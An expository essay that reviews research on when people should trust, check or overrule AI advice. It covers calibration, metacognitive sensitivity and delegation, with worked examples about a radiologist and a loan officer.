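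Suppose that 12 of the radiologist's 30 disagreements with the system concern scans from an old machine, on which the system does poorly. She is right about 8 of these and the system about 4. Among the other 18, she is right about 2 and the system about 16. A rational user would trust herself on the 12 and the system on the 18, getting 24 disagreements right and scoring 84. This is the highest score anyone could expect with this information, four points above the system's 80 but still short of 90.

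Suppose that she follows the system in 24 disagreements and trusts herself in the other six, chosen at random. Her expected score is 78, six points below the rational user's. Guo and colleagues split this shortfall by calculating the best score she could have expected while still following the system 24 times. She would score 82 by following it on all 18 scans from newer machines and 6 from the old one, and trusting herself on the remaining 6. She therefore loses two points by following too often (84 − 82), which they call reliance loss, and four by choosing the wrong cases (82 − 78), which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the four points available so that different experiments can be compared.

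The two losses suggest different remedies, but treating them separately would be a mistake. The rational user follows the system in 18 disagreements, so a supervisor might tell the radiologist to override it 12 times instead of 6. If she still chooses at random which recommendations to override, her reliance loss disappears but her expected score falls from 78 to 76. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

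In 2021, Bansal and colleagues reported that people and an AI system together did better on law-school admission questions than either did alone, but that explanations brought no further improvement. They suspected that explanations made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data with their framework and found that people did follow the system more often than was ideal, but that this did them little harm. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning against over-reliance would hardly have helped them.

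A reanalysis of Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews found that even a rational user would have gained little by taking the participants' judgements into account, because the system was so much better than they were. The participants had so little chance of beating the system that their failure to do so is almost no evidence of how well they used its advice.

The size of the discrimination loss is less certain than its importance. When every case is a different text, the researchers can't observe how often the user and the system are each right on that kind of case. Their main estimate assumes the rational user could have foreseen the observed outcomes, which overstates what was possible. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases. The framework also gives the user only two options, her own answer or the system's, while a radiologist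 can order another scan.

### Unequal stakes and the value of checking

Counting right answers treats all errors alike, although a missed tumour usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy. If it does ten times as much, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of a tumour is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Suppose the system's answer is "no tumour" and the radiologist, after weighing everything including that answer, puts the chance of one at 15 per cent. She should overrule the recommendation and order the biopsy, even though she thinks the recommendation is probably correct.

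Often the best choice is to find out more first. Checking a recommendation pays when:

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of checking

The loan officer can use this to decide when to spend twenty minutes calling an insurer. As before, a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $9,000, so a loan with a true default risk of 5 per cent is worth $500 to the bank on average. Suppose that among rejected applicants whose income fell sharply in a single year, one in four has a true risk of 5 per cent, and that a call would identify four out of five of them. The call is then worth 0.25 × 0.8 × $500, or $100, on average. If twenty minutes of the officer's time costs $40, he should make the call.

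For rejected files with nothing unusual in them, the chance of an error might be 1 in 50. The same call is then worth only $8, so he should follow the recommendation. He breaks even when the chance of an error is 1 in 10. If he also counts the loss to sound borrowers who are refused, more calls are worth making.

This rule assumes, optimistically, that a check never makes a decision worse. A moving story about a flood could persuade the officer to approve someone whose risk really is 18 per cent, which loses the bank $800 on average. If calls mislead him about one in ten of the applicants whom the system rightly rejected, the expected harm on the files with a sharp fall in income is 0.75 × 0.1 × $800, or $60, which cancels the entire net gain. On the ordinary files, the harm would be about $78 against a benefit of $8, so an instruction to check everything would lose money on them even if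 the calls took no time.

The officer doesn't know any of these probabilities precisely, but he only needs to know whether a file's probability is likely to be above or below 10 per cent. He can often judge that from a few of its features.

### Choosing a way of deciding

Doing the arithmetic for every file would use up the time it was meant to save. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) proposes how people could avoid this through metareasoning, which is reasoning about how to reason. In its model, people learn from experience to predict how well each strategy will work on a problem with certain features and how long it will take. They then choose the strategy with the best expected result after a deduction for the time it takes.

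In one experiment, people learned two procedures for sorting lists. One was quicker for lists that were short or nearly in order, and the other for long, jumbled ones. When people later had to choose a procedure for a new list, they tended to pick the quicker one. They could judge by the list's length and disorder, without trying both procedures on it.

The loan officer can similarly follow the recommendation, call the insurer or work through the whole file himself. He might learn to call whenever income fell sharply in one year and to follow the system otherwise. This rule takes seconds to apply. It also gives a more definite form to Karlan and Allen's idea of strategy selection, in which a strategy suits a case if its likely benefit, minus the effort it takes, is higher than that of the alternatives.

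But people can learn which strategy works only if they see the results. The officer notices the effort of every call immediately, but the bank never learns how rejected applicants would have done, so he can't find out if he is calling about them too rarely. With experience, he may well become quicker to follow recommendations to reject, and he would feel that he was becoming more efficient.

### Further choices with generative systems

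Users don't have to write a good request to get a risk score. In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024) argue that systems that write text or code require much more metacognition from their users. They compare the user to a manager who has to decide which work to delegate, explain it to the team and judge the results.

The user first has to know what she wants. Someone who writes an email to a senior colleague adopts a suitable tone without thinking about it, but if she asks a chatbot to write the email, she may have to specify the tone. A loan officer who asks a chatbot about the bakery has to decide whether he wants an estimate of the risk, a list of questions for the owner or a case to put to his manager. In one study that Tankelevitch and colleagues cite, writers found it much harder to give a system explicit instructions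 than to let it continue their own text, because they had to turn their attention from their argument to the instructions.

A poor result may come from a vague request, from a task the system can't do, or from chance, since the same request can produce different answers. The user should reword a vague request, do the work herself if the system can't, and try again if the cause was chance, but she can seldom tell from the answer which cause applies. Some people also persist with methods that don't work. Non-experts trying to improve a chatbot avoided effective ways of instructing it even after an interviewer had shown them that these worked.

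Longer output takes more effort to judge. The officer can quickly compare a single figure with his own estimate, but a five-page assessment of the bakery might take him an hour to verify. By the rule for checking, he should then leave more errors uncorrected unless the stakes are higher. People do lower their standards as effort increases. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite research in which people solving reasoning problems settled for answers they were less sure of when a problem took longer, even if they could reply "I don't know". Other experiments found that people judged an answer more likely to be correct because it appeared faster. A chatbot produces long answers quickly, so its users may feel less need to check them, even though long answers take more effort to check.

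The user must also decide whether to hand over the task at all. She should compare the time it takes to write the request, read the answer and correct it with the time it takes to do the work unaided. Programming students who used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, sometimes spent a long time editing its suggestions before giving up on them. One programmer had turned off the automatic suggestions and asked for help only with repetitive code or when unsure how to proceed. This looks like the kind of strategy selection Lieder and Griffiths describe.

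Tankelevitch and colleagues present this as a framework and a research programme. Much of their evidence comes from 2022 and 2023 tools or from older work on memory and reasoning, and they found no studies that measured and manipulated people's self-confidence during generative AI use. Newer models probably handle clumsy requests better, but they can also produce far more text to evaluate. Researchers have begun to observe these demands directly. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) had 15 people think aloud while they questioned a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, about imagined health problems such as migraine and high blood pressure. The participants had a description of the symptoms beside the chat window, whereas real patients have to work out for themselves which symptoms are worth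 mentioning.

### How people choose in practice

Two sets of experiments from 2026 suggest that people ask for help when it benefits them little and often accept the answer when they should not.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied when people choose to ask AI for help. They gave people in the United States small tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or summarising a short passage. Participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot below the answer box, and did so on 47 per cent of tasks. A separate group, who only read the tasks and said how they would do them, chose AI for 33 per cent. The gap was wider for the easier versions, at 38 against 20 per cent. On five tasks, including the sum, hardly anyone in the second group chose AI, but between 21 and 54 per cent of the people who did each task used it.

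Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI, but the comparison supports this only loosely. The second group said how they would prefer to do the task, which is not quite a prediction, and nobody's answer could be compared with their own behaviour. A single prompt counted as use, so the 47 per cent includes people who were curious about the chatbot or wanted to double-check an answer they already had.

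The evidence about time is stronger. In a second study, 600 people estimated how long the tasks would take, and 1,001 were assigned to do them either unaided or with the chatbot. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task on average, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to distinguish from chance. On the easier versions, people with the chatbot were ten seconds slower. The estimates for unaided work were quite accurate, but people with the chatbot took about twice as long as predicted. Composing the request took them longer than reading the answer.

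Accuracy may be a reason to use a chatbot, apart from speed. Before comparing the times, the researchers removed wrong or careless answers, which made up 4.7 per cent of unaided answers and 2.3 per cent of those given with AI. The difference is small, but someone with something at stake might think it worth ten seconds. The participants were online workers with little to lose, and all the tasks took under five minutes, so the results don't show whether people misjudge the benefit of AI on tasks that take an afternoon.

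A third study, with 592 people, tested whether experience corrects the misjudgement. Some participants had to do two tasks with the chatbot and others did two unaided. All then chose freely whether to use it on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it 44.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had started without it, and they were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. This makes it less likely that people will learn good strategies simply by using chatbots. A likely reason is that people who do a sum with a chatbot don't find out how long it would have taken them alone. But the researchers measured the effect within minutes, and part of it may be inertia.

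*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's output with little scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate reasoning. Its three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, examined what people do with such output, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

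Participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly, at random. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when its answers were right, and about 15 points less accurate when they were wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. The pattern persisted under time pressure in the second experiment, and with payment for correct answers and immediate feedback in the third.

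The 15-point drop shows that the chatbot led people into errors they would otherwise have avoided, on puzzles whose answers they could have checked in a minute. It doesn't show that having the chatbot was bad for them overall. On these figures, access raises average accuracy if the chatbot is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time (15 ÷ 40). A chatbot that nobody has tampered with makes far fewer mistakes on short puzzles than this one did, and participants who had learned that from experience had some reason to accept its answers unchecked.

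"Surrender" also describes a state of mind, which can't be inferred from accuracy alone. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have ignored the puzzle, or may have worked on it, reached a different answer and decided that the chatbot was more likely to be right. The second explanation is less plausible in the third experiment, because feedback showed participants that the chatbot was sometimes wrong and they could earn money by checking it. But they still had to judge for each puzzle whether their own reasoning was good enough to overrule the chatbot.

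## Knowing the limits of one's own judgement

To decide whether to overrule a chatbot or any other adviser, a user needs to know how likely she is to be right, as well as how often the adviser is wrong.

### Monitoring and control

Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, in *Knowing (Not) to Know* (2025), follow a long-standing division of metacognition into monitoring and control. Monitoring means estimating how well one's thinking is going, which produces a degree of confidence. Control means using that confidence to choose the next step, such as thinking for longer, asking for help or stopping. The loan officer monitors his thinking when he notices he is unsure about the bakery, and exercises control when he decides to call the insurer.

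People can rarely tell whether an answer is right while they are working it out, so they rely on cues. They tend to be more confident when an answer comes quickly or a problem looks familiar, and less confident when two pieces of evidence conflict. This confidence tracks accuracy better than chance, but it can mislead. An officer who has read 500 bakery files will read the next one easily, and that ease may make him confident even if most of his earlier judgements were poor.

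Poor monitoring and poor control need different remedies. An officer who has doubts but rejects the bakery anyway because the queue is long has poor control, and may need more time or a better rule. Being careful when in doubt won't help an officer with poor monitoring, who feels certain when he is wrong.

### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. If the officer says he is 70 per cent sure of each of 100 judgements, and 70 of them turn out to be correct, he is perfectly calibrated. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, use a common measure of how far people fall short of this. They sort a person's answers into groups by stated confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

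expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers × gap between its accuracy and its average confidence)

Metacognitive sensitivity, which *Knowing (Not) to Know* calls resolution, is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. An officer who is right in 70 of 100 judgements, and says he is 70 per cent confident in each, is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, because his confidence doesn't indicate which 30 are wrong.

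Researchers often measure sensitivity by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the officer was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 means that his confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that he was always more confident when he was right. The curve plots, for every possible confidence cut-off, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it.

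The AUC tends to be higher for people who are better at the task, which makes it hard to compare a novice's self-knowledge with an expert's. Psychologists correct for this with another measure, meta-d′. Ordinary d′ measures how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, such as scans with and without a tumour. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce her pattern of confidence if she judged her answers with all the evidence she used to reach them. If meta-d′ is lower than her actual d′, her confidence does not reflect all of that evidence.

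### Two users with the same accuracy

Consider two invented users, A and B, who are each right in 70 of 100 cases and feel confident in 50.

| | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 46 | 4 | 24 | 26 |
| **B** | 35 | 15 | 35 | 15 |

A was confident in 66 per cent of her right answers (46 of 70) and 13 per cent of her wrong ones (4 of 30). If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the probability that she was confident only in the right one is 0.66 × 0.87, or 0.57. The probability that she was equally confident in both is 0.38. Ties count as half, which adds 0.19, so her AUC is about 0.76. B was confident in half of her right answers and half of her wrong ones, so her AUC is 0.5.

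A and B each keep the 50 cases they are confident about and delegate the other 50 to an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time on any case. The adviser gets 40 of the delegated cases right for each of them. A gets 46 of her own cases right, for a total of 86, and B gets 35 right, for a total of 75. B is right on only 70 per cent of the cases she keeps, so she would have done better to delegate everything and score 80.

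A can reach 86 only if she also knows roughly how often her confident and unsure answers are correct. The next table shows what happens if each user compares her stated confidence with the adviser's 80 per cent and decides a case herself when her confidence is higher.

| User | Stated confidence | AUC | Calibration error | Cases kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, well calibrated | 92% or 48% | 0.76 | 0 | 50 | 86 |
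| A, overconfident | 99% or 90% | 0.76 | 24.5 points | 100 | 70 |
| B, always the same | 70% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| B, going by her hunches | 90% or 50% | 0.5 | 20 points | 50 | 75 |

Overconfidence leaves A's AUC unchanged, because she is still surer of her better answers. But she now believes that even her doubtful answers beat the adviser's, so she never asks for help and loses 16 points. B does best if she admits that she can't tell her good answers from her bad ones and hands every case to the adviser. If she goes by her hunches instead, her average stated confidence is 70 per cent, the same as her accuracy, so a supervisor who asked her at the end of the day how many cases she had got right would find nothing wrong.

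### When people choose what to hand over

In August 2018, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues had 449 workers from Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible labels for each (*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, 2022). One group classified every photograph alone. Another group could hand any photograph to Inception v3, an image classifier from Google. When deciding whether to do so, these workers knew the classifier's accuracy but not its answer, which would then count as theirs.

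The researchers also tested what happened when the classifier did the delegating. They had a third group classify all the photographs, and afterwards paired each member with the classifier. They used the classifier's answer wherever its confidence score was at least 71.7 per cent, the average accuracy of people working alone, and the person's answer for the rest.

| Who decides | Photographs classified correctly |
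|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who may delegate to the classifier | 74.0% |
| Classifier alone | 77.0% |
| Classifier, which may delegate to people | 87.0% |

Being able to delegate improved people's accuracy by 2.4 points, a gain that could be due to chance, and they remained less accurate than the classifier. When the classifier delegated, accuracy was ten points higher than when it worked alone, and only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the classifier alone. Choosing the right answer whenever either the person or the classifier had it would have given an accuracy of 89.9 per cent, so the classifier's simple rule achieved most of the possible gain.

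Among the 59 easier photographs, which at least 70 per cent of people could classify, people sensibly delegated the harder ones more often. Among the 41 hardest, how often they delegated a photograph was unrelated to its difficulty.

Fügener and colleagues considered three possible reasons for this. People might not have thought of a good rule for delegating, they might have been reluctant to use the classifier, or they might not have known which photographs they were getting wrong. In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every photograph they rated below 4, and for a third group the software applied this rule automatically.

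| Condition | Photographs delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule taught | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who learned the rule delegated more than twice as much, so reluctance to delegate does not explain the poor results. Even enforcing the rule gained only 2.7 points over free choice, a barely significant difference, and neither version of the rule clearly beat the classifier's 77 per cent. The researchers conclude that people lacked "metaknowledge", or knowledge of what they knew.

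That conclusion is too broad, given one of their own results. Among the photographs that people in the free-choice group kept, accuracy was 43 per cent at certainty 1, 52 at certainty 2, 68 at certainty 3 and 87 at certainty 4. People were right twice as often when they felt certain as when they felt unsure, so they did know something about their limits. But they couldn't rank the hard photographs by difficulty, since the average certainty they reported for each one was unrelated to how many of them got it right.

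Another cause may have been that people and the classifier found some of the same photographs difficult. The figure of 89.9 per cent implies that the classifier was right on about 64 per cent of the photographs people got wrong (18.2 of 28.3), well below its average. The same overlap would hurt User A. If her adviser were still right 80 per cent of the time overall, but on all of the cases she feels confident about and only 60 per cent of the others, she would score 76 per cent by keeping her confident cases and 80 per cent by delegating everything. She knows her own limits as well as before, but she also needs to know where the adviser is weak.

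Feedback did not help in a third experiment, which Fügener and colleagues ran in February 2021 with 289 people. After each photograph, some participants saw their own answer, the classifier's and the correct one. They classified 54.4 per cent of photographs correctly and delegated 12.4 per cent, compared with 53.4 and 12.0 per cent for those without feedback. At least half of the participants in each group delegated no more than one photograph in a hundred. The result is weak evidence because accuracy was some 20 points lower than in 2018. The researchers attribute this to careless work by online participants during the pandemic, and careless participants may also have given the feedback little attention.

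A last experiment used blurred versions of the photographs. The classifier's accuracy fell from 77 to 54 per cent, and people working alone reached 48 per cent. The classifier could still reach about 63 per cent by delegating some photographs to people. Its confidence remained useful for choosing which photographs to delegate, even though its answers had become much worse.

### How far the image experiments apply

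Participants in the first experiment earned $4.45 on average for almost an hour's work, and five cents depended on each photograph. Fügener and colleagues chose an ordinary task because they argue that results from a task requiring no training are more likely to apply to other tasks. They also cite research in which training hardly improved people's knowledge of their own limits, and in which trained physicians judged themselves less accurately than inexperienced people did. But we can't tell from an hour of feedback on photographs what a radiologist learns from ten years of biopsy results.

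The conditions also favoured the classifier. The photographs came from the same large collection as its training data, and its confidence scores averaged 76.9 per cent on a set where it got 77 per cent right. A bank that lends to a new kind of borrower can't count on an algorithm's confidence scores to match its accuracy so closely.

These participants delegated without seeing the classifier's answer, so the results apply more to a loan officer who hands a batch of files to an algorithm than to one who reads its recommendation on each file.

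Some evidence suggests that professionals misjudge themselves too. In one of the experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, German estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments in large cities, and a prediction counted as correct if it came within 10 per cent. Agents who had seen no explanation of the AI expected to be right 54 per cent of the time but were right only 11 per cent. They had just eight facts about each apartment and could not visit it, so they may know their limits better in the areas where they work. But before they stated their confidence, they had seen what information they would get.

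### Misjudging oneself and relying on advice

People who think too highly of their own answers should, in theory, reject too much advice. *Knowing About Knowing*, by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, found this pattern in a study of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of the least competent people to overestimate themselves most. In the study, 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI system. Those who did poorly and overestimated their scores relied on the system significantly less than the other participants.

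This is a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to overestimate themselves. Poor reasoners may reject advice because they are overconfident or because they are worse at seeing why it is right, and either cause would produce the same figures.

The researchers then tried to correct people's self-assessments with a tutorial. It showed participants the correct answers to questions they had got wrong and explained why those answers were right and their own were wrong. Their self-assessments became more accurate, and those who had overestimated themselves relied on the system more appropriately. Those who had underestimated themselves did significantly worse in both reliance and scores. Across all participants, the improvement in reliance and performance was not statistically significant.

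He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have led the underestimators to think themselves better than the system. A person who is right 60 per cent of the time but believes it is 40 will rightly follow an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time, and she should still follow it after learning her true accuracy. Learning this makes her decisions worse only if it also changes her view of which of them is more accurate. Before the tutorial, underestimators relied on the system more appropriately than people who assessed themselves accurately, so accurate self-assessment does not guarantee good reliance.

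Ma and colleagues studied people's confidence in single answers rather than in a total score, because users have to decide case by case. They call an answer mismatched if the person was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. In their first study, people predicted incomes, stated their confidence, saw an AI system's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Mismatches were associated with higher error rates and less appropriate reliance. This too is a correlation, and hard cases could explain some of it if they make people misjudge both themselves and the advice.

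Their third study comes closer to showing a cause, because the researchers changed people's confidence and compared the results with those of people who had no help with calibration. People whose confidence became better calibrated rejected good advice less often and performed better, but they did not accept bad advice any less often.

One plausible reason for this lopsided result is that most people start out overconfident. A method that corrects this will mainly lower their confidence, so they will accept more of both the correct and the incorrect recommendations. That raises their scores if the system is usually right. To reduce over-reliance, the method would have to raise their confidence when they are right and the system is wrong, which requires sensitivity as well as calibration.

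### Judging one's own work after using a chatbot

People who answer questions with a chatbot's help have to judge answers that are partly the chatbot's. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and access to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which they had to message at least once per question. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

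Participants estimated that they had answered 16.5 questions correctly on average, but the actual average was 13.0. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. The mean AUC, which measures how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For 36 people, confidence was unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when they were wrong.

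The researchers compared these participants with 3,543 people who had averaged 9.5 on the same test without AI in an earlier study. They estimated that the general tendency of people to overestimate themselves was about twice as strong among the ChatGPT users. But the two groups came from different studies, so Fernandes and colleagues ran a second experiment with 452 people, some of whom had no access to ChatGPT. This time they promised a small bonus for accurate self-estimates.

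| Group | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Without ChatGPT (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 0.61 |

People overestimated their scores by almost the same amount with and without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher and estimated their scores 3.5 points higher, so their estimates accounted for the help almost exactly. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) interprets the work of Fernandes and colleagues as showing that the gap between performance and self-assessment widens with AI. The second experiment, which made the fairer comparison, does not support this. But it is also flawed, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without ChatGPT and only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

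People who used ChatGPT and people who didn't may nevertheless have misjudged different things. Those without it could only misjudge their own reasoning. In the first experiment, 145 of the 246 participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the question and taking its answer. On average, participants estimated that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 questions right, but it actually averaged 13.7. Someone who copies its answers and overestimates her score has mainly overestimated ChatGPT. Practice at judging her own reasoning would probably do little to correct that.

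The Dunning-Kruger effect largely disappeared among ChatGPT users in both experiments, although the weakest quarter still overestimated themselves more than the strongest did. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates a bias everyone shares from random error in people's knowledge of their own skill. Such error makes self-assessment worst among the weakest performers. They found clear evidence of it among people without ChatGPT, but not among ChatGPT users. Scores also varied less with ChatGPT, as one would expect when many people submit answers from the same source.

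Participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly also overestimated their scores more, which seems to count against teaching people about AI. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But the study doesn't show that literacy causes overconfidence. The correlation was 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second, so self-rated understanding was associated with about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimation. Because participants rated their own understanding, those inclined to flatter themselves would tend to report both a high test score and a good knowledge of AI. Testing what participants actually knew about AI would help to separate these explanations.

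In the second experiment, people who rated their technical understanding higher had slightly lower AUCs. The first experiment showed no significant link, so the result may not be reliable.

### Confidence that comes from the system

The confidence figure that a system displays with its advice may change users' confidence in their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, found that people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. The shift partly persisted after the AI was removed, and it made most users' confidence a poorer match for their accuracy. Because the experiment was randomised, it supports a causal claim about the AI's influence. According to Koch, immediate feedback on people's answers reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

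The influence is a problem because the system's confidence figure is about its own judgement, not the user's. If a classifier gives an 80 per cent probability that a scan shows no tumour, a radiologist may have good reason to believe there is no tumour, but no reason to think she would have read the scan correctly by herself. If the same scans are hard for both, she might reasonably become less sure of herself when the system's confidence is low, but that does not justify carrying the system's confidence over to work she does without it.

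Suppose A, who is well calibrated, asks a colleague for a second reading whenever she puts her chance of being right below 60 per cent. She asks about all 50 of her unsure cases, 26 of which are errors. She then works for some months with a system that reports 80 per cent confidence on every scan, and her own confidence moves halfway towards it. It falls from 92 to 86 per cent on the cases she was sure of and rises from 48 to 64 per cent on the unsure ones. She is still more confident in her better answers, so her AUC remains 0.76, but she no longer asks for second readings because her confidence is always above 60 per cent. This example assumes a much larger and more lasting shift than anyone has demonstrated, but a smaller one would also matter for cases close to her threshold.

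### Explanations that change people's view of themselves

Researchers usually expect an explanation of an AI system to help people judge the system. *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested in two experiments whether it also helps people judge their own ability. In the first, 149 German estate agents each had four apartments to price. Before starting, a randomly chosen group saw graphs of how the AI's predictions depended on each feature, such as living space or year of construction. All the agents then decided which predictions to delegate to the AI, without knowing what it would predict. The second experiment followed the same plan, but with people who worked in finance and insurance predicting whether borrowers had repaid each of 30 loans.

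| Group | Explanation | Confidence above accuracy by | Cases delegated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents | No | 43 points | 41% | average error €335,000 |
| Estate agents | Yes | 29 points | 54% | average error €184,000 |
| Finance workers | No | 12 points | 53.5% | 63.2% correct |
| Finance workers | Yes | 4 points | 59.1% | 66.0% correct |

Calibration improved mainly because confidence fell. Estate agents who saw the explanation expected to be right 44 per cent of the time instead of 54, but they were not significantly more accurate (14 per cent against 11). Since their opinion of the AI's accuracy did not change reliably, they seem to have concluded only that they were worse at the task than they had thought.

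The AI's average error was only €114,000, so agents would have gained by delegating more apartments even if they had picked them at random. There is evidence that the explanation also helped them pick better. On the apartments they kept for themselves, their average error was €290,000 with the explanation and €478,000 without it. The researchers made agents take one of their four decisions before seeing any details of the apartment, and the explanation brought no improvement on those decisions. If the graphs had taught agents to price apartments better, their predictions for those apartments should have improved too. Agents with the explanation would still have done better by delegating everything.

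The random assignment shows that explanations changed people's confidence and their delegation, but it does not by itself show that people delegated better because their confidence had changed. To examine that link, the researchers used a statistical model and attributed about 23 per cent of the increase in the agents' delegation to better calibration. The explanations also made agents trust the AI more. Using a similar model, the researchers attributed 31 per cent of the increase in delegation to trust, but none of the improvement in how well agents chose.

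The loan experiment also measured sensitivity. The researchers had first tested the loans on other people, who were right about 80.5 per cent of the time on an easier set and 46.2 per cent on a harder one. Without the explanation, finance workers were almost equally confident about both sets, at 69.8 per cent for the easier loans and 67.5 per cent for the harder ones. With it, their confidence was 66.2 per cent for the easier loans and 61.0 per cent for the harder ones. The gap in confidence more than doubled, from 2.3 points to 5.2, but the gap in accuracy it should reflect was 34 points. People were already underconfident about the easier loans, and the explanation moved their confidence further below their probable accuracy.

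Confidence fell mainly among people who said that the AI's way of predicting differed from their own, and hardly changed among those who thought it was similar. For example, a loan officer who has always ignored whether an applicant is a new customer may start to doubt his judgement of new customers when he learns that the system gives this great weight. This comparison is less secure than the main result, because participants reported the similarity after seeing the explanation, and those who noticed a difference may already have been more self-critical. Von Zahn and colleagues also expect that explanations of a system that has learned a spurious pattern would mislead people about their own ability, but they did not test such a system. An officer who rightly ignores an irrelevant fact could then lose confidence in a sound judgement because the system uses that fact.

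## Knowing where the algorithm fails

Even a radiologist who knows exactly how reliable her own readings are needs to know where the system that advises her fails. Suppose the system is right about 900 of 1,000 scans, made up of 855 of the 900 from newer machines but only 45 of the 100 from an old one. If she is right 80 per cent of the time on both, she should follow the system on the newer scans and trust herself on the others. She could then expect to get 935 scans right (855 + 80). If she knew only the system's 90 per cent average, she would always follow it and get 900 right. The average would also mislead a clinic where half the scans come from old machines, since the system would be right there only 70 per cent of the time.

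*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong. A user's mental model, here, is her idea of where that boundary lies. It need not include how the system calculates its answers. If a system tends to misread scans from a particular machine, for example, a radiologist only has to know that and check which machine took the scan.

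### Brittleness and opacity

A system is brittle if it performs well on ordinary cases but fails badly when the input changes slightly or in an unusual way, as with the altered photograph of the panda. A system is opaque if people can't find out what information it used or how it reached its answer. Karlan and Allen point out that a neural network can be opaque even to its programmers, because it learns largely by itself and may have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

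A printed scorecard might be brittle, giving absurd results for anyone paid in a foreign currency, but it isn't opaque, because a loan officer could see why. With an opaque system, nobody can tell from its inner workings where it will fail, so users have to learn this from its behaviour.

Karlan and Allen recommend using neural networks cautiously. They consider it an overreaction to avoid them for all important decisions, since networks can find patterns in data that are much too complicated for people. In their view, a practically wise user reacts to weaknesses that other people have reported and also tries the system on hard and unusual cases to discover its limits. This testing broadens her knowledge and helps her form strategies good enough to predict how a case will turn out before it arises. Anyone who wants users to become wise should therefore give them a safe way to test the system's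 limits.

### What a user can learn by testing

Some tests don't require a known correct answer. The loan officer could enter the bakery's figures again with the income from the year before the flood. If the estimated risk fell from 18 to 7 per cent, he would know that the bad year explained the rejection. He still wouldn't know whether 18 per cent overstated the risk. To find that out, he would need records of past loans to businesses that had closed after a flood, and the bank may have very few.

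The number of test cases limits what he can discover:

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Here *f* is the system's failure rate on that kind of case and *n* is the number of cases he tries. If the system fails on 20 per cent of them, ten tests have an 89 per cent chance of revealing a failure. If it fails on 2 per cent, the chance is only 18 per cent, and he would need 149 tests to raise it to 95 per cent. A short trial can reveal frequent failures, but ten cases without one give little assurance that the system is reliable.

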